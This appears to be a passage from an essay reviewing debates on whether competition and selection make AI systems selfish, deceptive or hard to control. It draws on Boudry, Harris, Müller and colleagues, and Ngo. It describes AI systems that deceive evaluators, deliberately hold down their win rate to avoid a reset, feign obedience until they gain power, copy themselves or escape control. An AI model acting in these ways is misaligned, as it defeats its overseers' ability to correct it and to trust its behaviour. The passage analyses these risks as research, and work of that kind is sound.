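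They also argue that market competition needn't make a technology more dangerous. Flying became safer while airlines competed for passengers, because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and its developers understand so little of how it works. But breeders selected animals and crops for thousands of years without understanding genetics. Sometimes this went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous.

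Unlike a dog, an advanced AI system might work out what its breeders are selecting for, and could then hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system must already be selfish, so the objection assumes what it needs to explain. If natural selection were the cause, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good answer to the claim that selection creates the selfishness but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't make a deceptive system less dangerous if the selfishness comes from somewhere else.

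Boudry and Friederich make an exception for AI systems that "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision. They agree with Hendrycks that the results could be disastrous if these systems also varied and competed for computing power or money. They borrow an extreme example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled park where millions of robots fight for control of a factory, and the winners use it to build more robots like themselves.

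### A model in which deceiving people pays

What if people control how widely AI systems spread, but the systems design their own successors? Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models this case. Program $m$ designs program $n$ as its successor with probability $Q_{nm}$, and people decide how much computing power $f_m$ to give to $m$'s descendants. If $y_m(t)$ is the amount of program $m$ in generation $t$, then

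$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\, f_m\, y_m(t)$$

In biology, mutations are small and roughly reversible. Harris instead assumes that designs form a branching tree in which no program ever recurs, since a successor may have little in common with its parent.

Fitness, which here means the computing power that people allocate, doesn't have to increase in this model. Each program might design a slightly worse one, and people can only choose among the programs they get. Harris therefore assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least a fixed probability $\eta$ of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. He proves that average fitness then approaches the highest value that any line of descent can reach. Locked copies preserve each good design, and the fastest-growing ones eventually make up almost the whole population.

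Now suppose that a program's fitness is the sum of a part $f_C$ earned through real capability and a part $f_D$ earned by deceiving its human evaluators. Harris assumes that programs pass on the two traits independently, so a deceptive program is no better or worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. The sum can then reach its maximum only if both parts do, so selection maximises deception along with capability.

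A small advantage is enough for one design to take over a population. Suppose two fixed designs are equally capable, but one gets 10% more computing power per generation by misleading its evaluators. If it starts as 1% of the population, it makes up 54% after 50 generations and over 99% after 100.

But deception spreads only if its gains outweigh the losses from being caught. If evaluators caught more than one in eleven of the misleading copies in each generation and gave them nothing, the honest design would take over. A third design that misled people without getting caught would still beat both.

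Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, such as performance on a computing task, instead of human judgement. Systems might still exploit flaws in the tests, but selection would no longer favour deceiving people in particular. Most game leagues already work this way, since the rules determine the winner. StarCraft agents may learn to mislead each other, but no human judges them. The language models in El and Zou's experiment were closer to selection by human judgement, because they were trained to copy messages that a simulated audience preferred.

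The model leaves out communication and strategic interaction between AI systems. In it, a program's fitness doesn't depend on which other programs are present, so Harris's result doesn't cover the frequency-dependent payoffs that make a league different from an ordinary test.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

*Evolvable AI*, the 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that Boudry answered, makes a distinction much like the one between domesticated and feral systems. It contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. According to the paper, selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. One of its examples is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and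 processing time. Parasites evolved there without anyone designing them.

Müller and colleagues don't find the comparison with dogs reassuring. Breeders mostly changed traits that had no effect on their control over the animals, such as fur colour or the taste of milk, but AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system escape control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, also reports the researchers' warning that imperfect control over reproduction will itself select for ways to escape that control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The undetected deceiver in the example above would spread for the same reason.

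Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that chess programs have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. This shows that skill at a task doesn't automatically bring a desire to dominate. But it is weak evidence about more general systems, because no legal chess move affects whether someone switches the computer off.

Boudry also disputes how close AI development has come to being an ecosystem. Müller and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents and has them rewrite their own code. Boudry replies that the agents that reproduce are largely those that do well on coding tests, and people chose the tests. If hobbyists, companies and criminals all select AI systems for different purposes, he sees them as many breeders rather than as a form of blind selection. That might produce harmful systems, but the harm would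 reflect what those people wanted.

He does think that some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them. He expects a long arms race, as with computer viruses, in which neither side wins permanently.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even breeders can fail, because they can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system failed in one situation out of 10,000, 1,000 random tests would miss it about 90% of the time. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but say the abilities make an ecosystem possible.

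In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) think that regulators can't use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Training leagues are easier to classify. The developers' code determines which models get saved, copied or deleted, so a league is a breeder's system on either side's terms.

### Saved snapshots get no reward for being saved

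Reinforcement learning doesn't reward a model for surviving in a league, even though the league keeps some models for months and discards others. It changes a network according to its actions in a game and how the result compares with its usual one, and the update doesn't depend on what happens to the weights after the game. When DeepMind's software saves a snapshot, the learner gets no reward for it, and the snapshot never learns again, however many games it plays.

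AlphaStar's main exploiters show how little the league rewards survival. An exploiter is reset once it beats the main agents in over 70% of games, so it could delay the reset until its time limit by keeping its win rate at 69%. This would require losing some games on purpose, but training penalises losses and would push it towards winning those games and being reset sooner.

Nor do later models inherit a successful snapshot's strategy. The main agents learn to beat it, so its success spreads countermeasures instead of copies.

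This argument covers only what training reinforces. A model that already had a lasting goal, and understood that training might change it, could have a reason to behave well during training to keep that goal. Boudry and Friederich set this kind of deception aside. AlphaStar's agents observed only the game, so they lacked the information to form such a plan, but a language model whose training data describes how developers train AI systems might be able to form one.

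### What changes when winners are copied?

Population-based training restores the link between success and copies. A trait can then spread because networks with the trait get copied more often, even if the reward within each game doesn't reinforce it. Harris's paper sets out the Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary biology that separates this effect from others:

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\, z\right) + \sum_n x_n^{\text{sel}}\,(z'_n - z_n)$$

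Here $z$ is the strength of a trait, $\bar z$ is its average in the population, $f$ is the number of copies that each type leaves, and $\bar f$ is the average of $f$. The covariance is positive if networks with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term is the average change in the trait between parent and offspring, weighted by each type's share $x_n^{\text{sel}}$ after copying. In biology this change comes from mutation, but in population-based training it would come mostly from gradient descent.

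Suppose half the networks have a trait that gets them 10% more copies than the rest. Copying raises their share from 50% to 52.4%. If the trait also makes them lose more games, training will tend to remove it. If 5% of the networks with the trait lose it before the next round of copying, their share falls to 49.8%, so the trait declines even though copying favours it. Copying and training both favour a trait that helps a network win.

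Training would therefore favour a drive to survive only if it got an agent copied more often by some means other than better play. The Capture the Flag agents had no such means, because they could affect which agents the system copied through their results but couldn't change the copying rule or tamper with the ratings.

The agents' internal rewards are the closest thing in these designs to evolved instincts. The reward for tagging opponents doubled over the run, so selection strengthened something like aggression, but only in a game where tagging helped a team win. Selection could not favour anything like a fear of deletion.

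Language models that could write to their evaluators, or access the computers they trained on, would have more ways to affect whether they were copied. Persuading an evaluator or altering a score could then spread through the population just as tagging did. The developers would still be breeders in Boudry's sense, but they would have less control over which traits they selected.

### Power as a means of winning

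The second argument, instrumental convergence, does not depend on copying. Bostrom and Omohundro argue that survival and resources help with almost any goal. Boudry quotes Stuart Russell's version: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead."

Competition can strengthen this effect even if the rivals' goals rarely clash. Suppose two agents share control of ten tools, and each will later need one of them, chosen at random. With five tools each, an agent has a 50% chance of controlling the one it needs. If it seizes one from its rival, its chance rises to 60% and the rival's falls to 40%. Both therefore have a reason to fight over tools, even though they will need the same one only 10% of the time.

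Now suppose they can lend each other tools they don't need. With five tools each, both have a 95% chance of getting the right one, because an agent fails only when the other holds that tool and needs it too. Seizing a tool raises an agent's chance by one percentage point, to 96%, so even a slight penalty makes it not worth doing. In a two-player zero-sum game, no such arrangement can help both sides, since anything one gains the other loses. A model trained only on these games would practise taking things but never making deals.

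Several of the experiments described earlier fit this pattern. Agents shot rivals to get more apples, hiders locked up boxes so that seekers couldn't use them, and DeepNash concealed its strongest pieces. In each case the agents were rewarded for something else, and control or concealment helped them get that reward. Boudry doubts that this generalises into a drive for dominance and calls the argument from instrumental convergence "weak and speculative". The games support him in one respect, because the behaviour increased reward only within the game. A StarCraft agent learns to protect its buildings because it loses without them, but its reward doesn't depend on whether anyone runs its network again.

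Developers decide where that limit lies. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point in the current game to keep a resource worth half a point in each later game. Training penalises this sacrifice if it scores each game separately, but can reinforce it if it adds up the scores of four linked games, because the agent then gains half a point overall. The apple-gathering agents also attacked more when they put more weight on future rewards. Longer tasks, or resources that carry over between tasks, would therefore strengthen the incentive to build up power early.

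### Ngo's case for multi-agent training

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that competition among many agents might be how developers first produce general intelligence. A learner needs a long series of tasks that are neither too easy nor impossible, which could be very hard to design by hand. Self-play creates such a series automatically for a game like Go. Ngo thought that many agents in a rich simulated world might create one for general skills, as other people did for our ancestors.

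If so, he expected the most interesting behaviour to have little to do with the reward. Agents rewarded for gathering simulated food might learn to communicate, form alliances or predict how objects move, because these skills would help against rivals. The developers would care far more about these skills than about the food.

The danger is that agents might also acquire lasting motivations, such as a desire for resources, because these were useful in almost every situation they met. Ngo imagines a developer who later retrains such an agent to run a company without hoarding resources for itself. The agent could lose its old goal, or it could keep the goal and decide that the best way to achieve it is to feign obedience until it has more power. He thinks the second outcome is more likely because it takes only one extra inference, whereas the first requires a short period of retraining to remove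 a goal that a very long period of training had reinforced.

He proposed shaping the agents' motivations during the long training phase instead. People, or characters representing them, would give instructions inside the simulated world, and agents would receive large rewards for obeying. The instructions needn't resemble real tasks, but they should often conflict with the agents' existing goals, so that obedience isn't just another way to get resources.

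Ngo had other suggestions too:

- Give a powerful agent a poor view of its surroundings, so that it benefits from following a weaker agent that can see more.
- Use competition to develop intelligence at first, then move the agents to simpler and safer kinds of training.
- If the intelligence belongs to a whole group of agents, limit it by reducing the group's size or restricting communication.

Readers of the proposal objected that agents might obey only because obedience got them resources or kept them alive, which would leave their original goals in place. Automatic scoring could also reward the wrong behaviour. If a program tells agents to jump and then rewards them for staying off the ground, they may learn to leap off cliffs. To address the first problem, Ngo proposed introducing instructions early, perhaps a fifth of the way through training instead of near the end, and choosing ones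 that directly oppose the agents' existing motivations, though he accepted that the concern remained.

Developers have mostly trained the most capable systems since then in a different order. They first train a language model on human writing, then improve it with reinforcement learning, sometimes including self-play. If Ngo is right that early motivations resist later training, a short period of competition at the end should not easily replace what the model learned from people either. But that protection weakens as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training. Human writing also contains plenty of rivalry and ambition, which competition could strengthen.

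### How could anyone tell whether a drive to win outlasts the game?

To test whether competition has given a model the goal of beating rivals, a researcher would need to put the trained model where beating a rival no longer earns any reward, and see whether it still gives up reward to do so. Better play in a new game would show only that its skills transfer, as they did when the Sumo wrestlers kept their balance in a simulated wind and when SPIRAL's language models improved at mathematics.

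The apple game would be a good place to start. After training agents where apples are scarce, the researcher could move them to new worlds and look for the following differences:

| New setting | Habit from the old game | Lasting drive to beat rivals |
|---|---|---|
| No beam, but movable walls | the agent ignores its rival | it uses the walls to shut the rival out |
| Plentiful apples, so attacks only waste time | attacks fade as the agent adapts | attacks continue despite the lost apples |
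| Both agents share every reward | the agent learns to help its partner | it keeps control of apples even when this lowers the shared score |
| A switch that starts the next game early | the agent uses it only if that earns more apples | it delays the switch while it is behind |

One row wouldn't settle the question. An agent might keep firing in a world full of apples because it hadn't yet noticed the change, or ignore the walls because it didn't know how to move them. If it kept competing in several new ways, despite having enough experience to learn that this left it worse off, its behaviour would be much harder to explain as habit.

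The researcher would also need comparison groups. Agents trained with the same reward against frozen rivals would show whether the behaviour depends on the rivals learning too, and agents trained alone would show how much of it comes from gathering apples. To test whether copying matters, the researcher could train one population in which winners are copied over losers and another in which they aren't, with the same opponents and amount of training. For language models, the essential comparison is with the same model before it competed. Boudry argues that apparently malicious behaviour by these models is largely a continuation of the stories people write, so a model that plots against a rival after self-play may have been just as likely to do so before.

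None of the competitive experiments described so far included this combination of tests, so it is still unclear whether any goal of winning carries over to new settings along with the skills.
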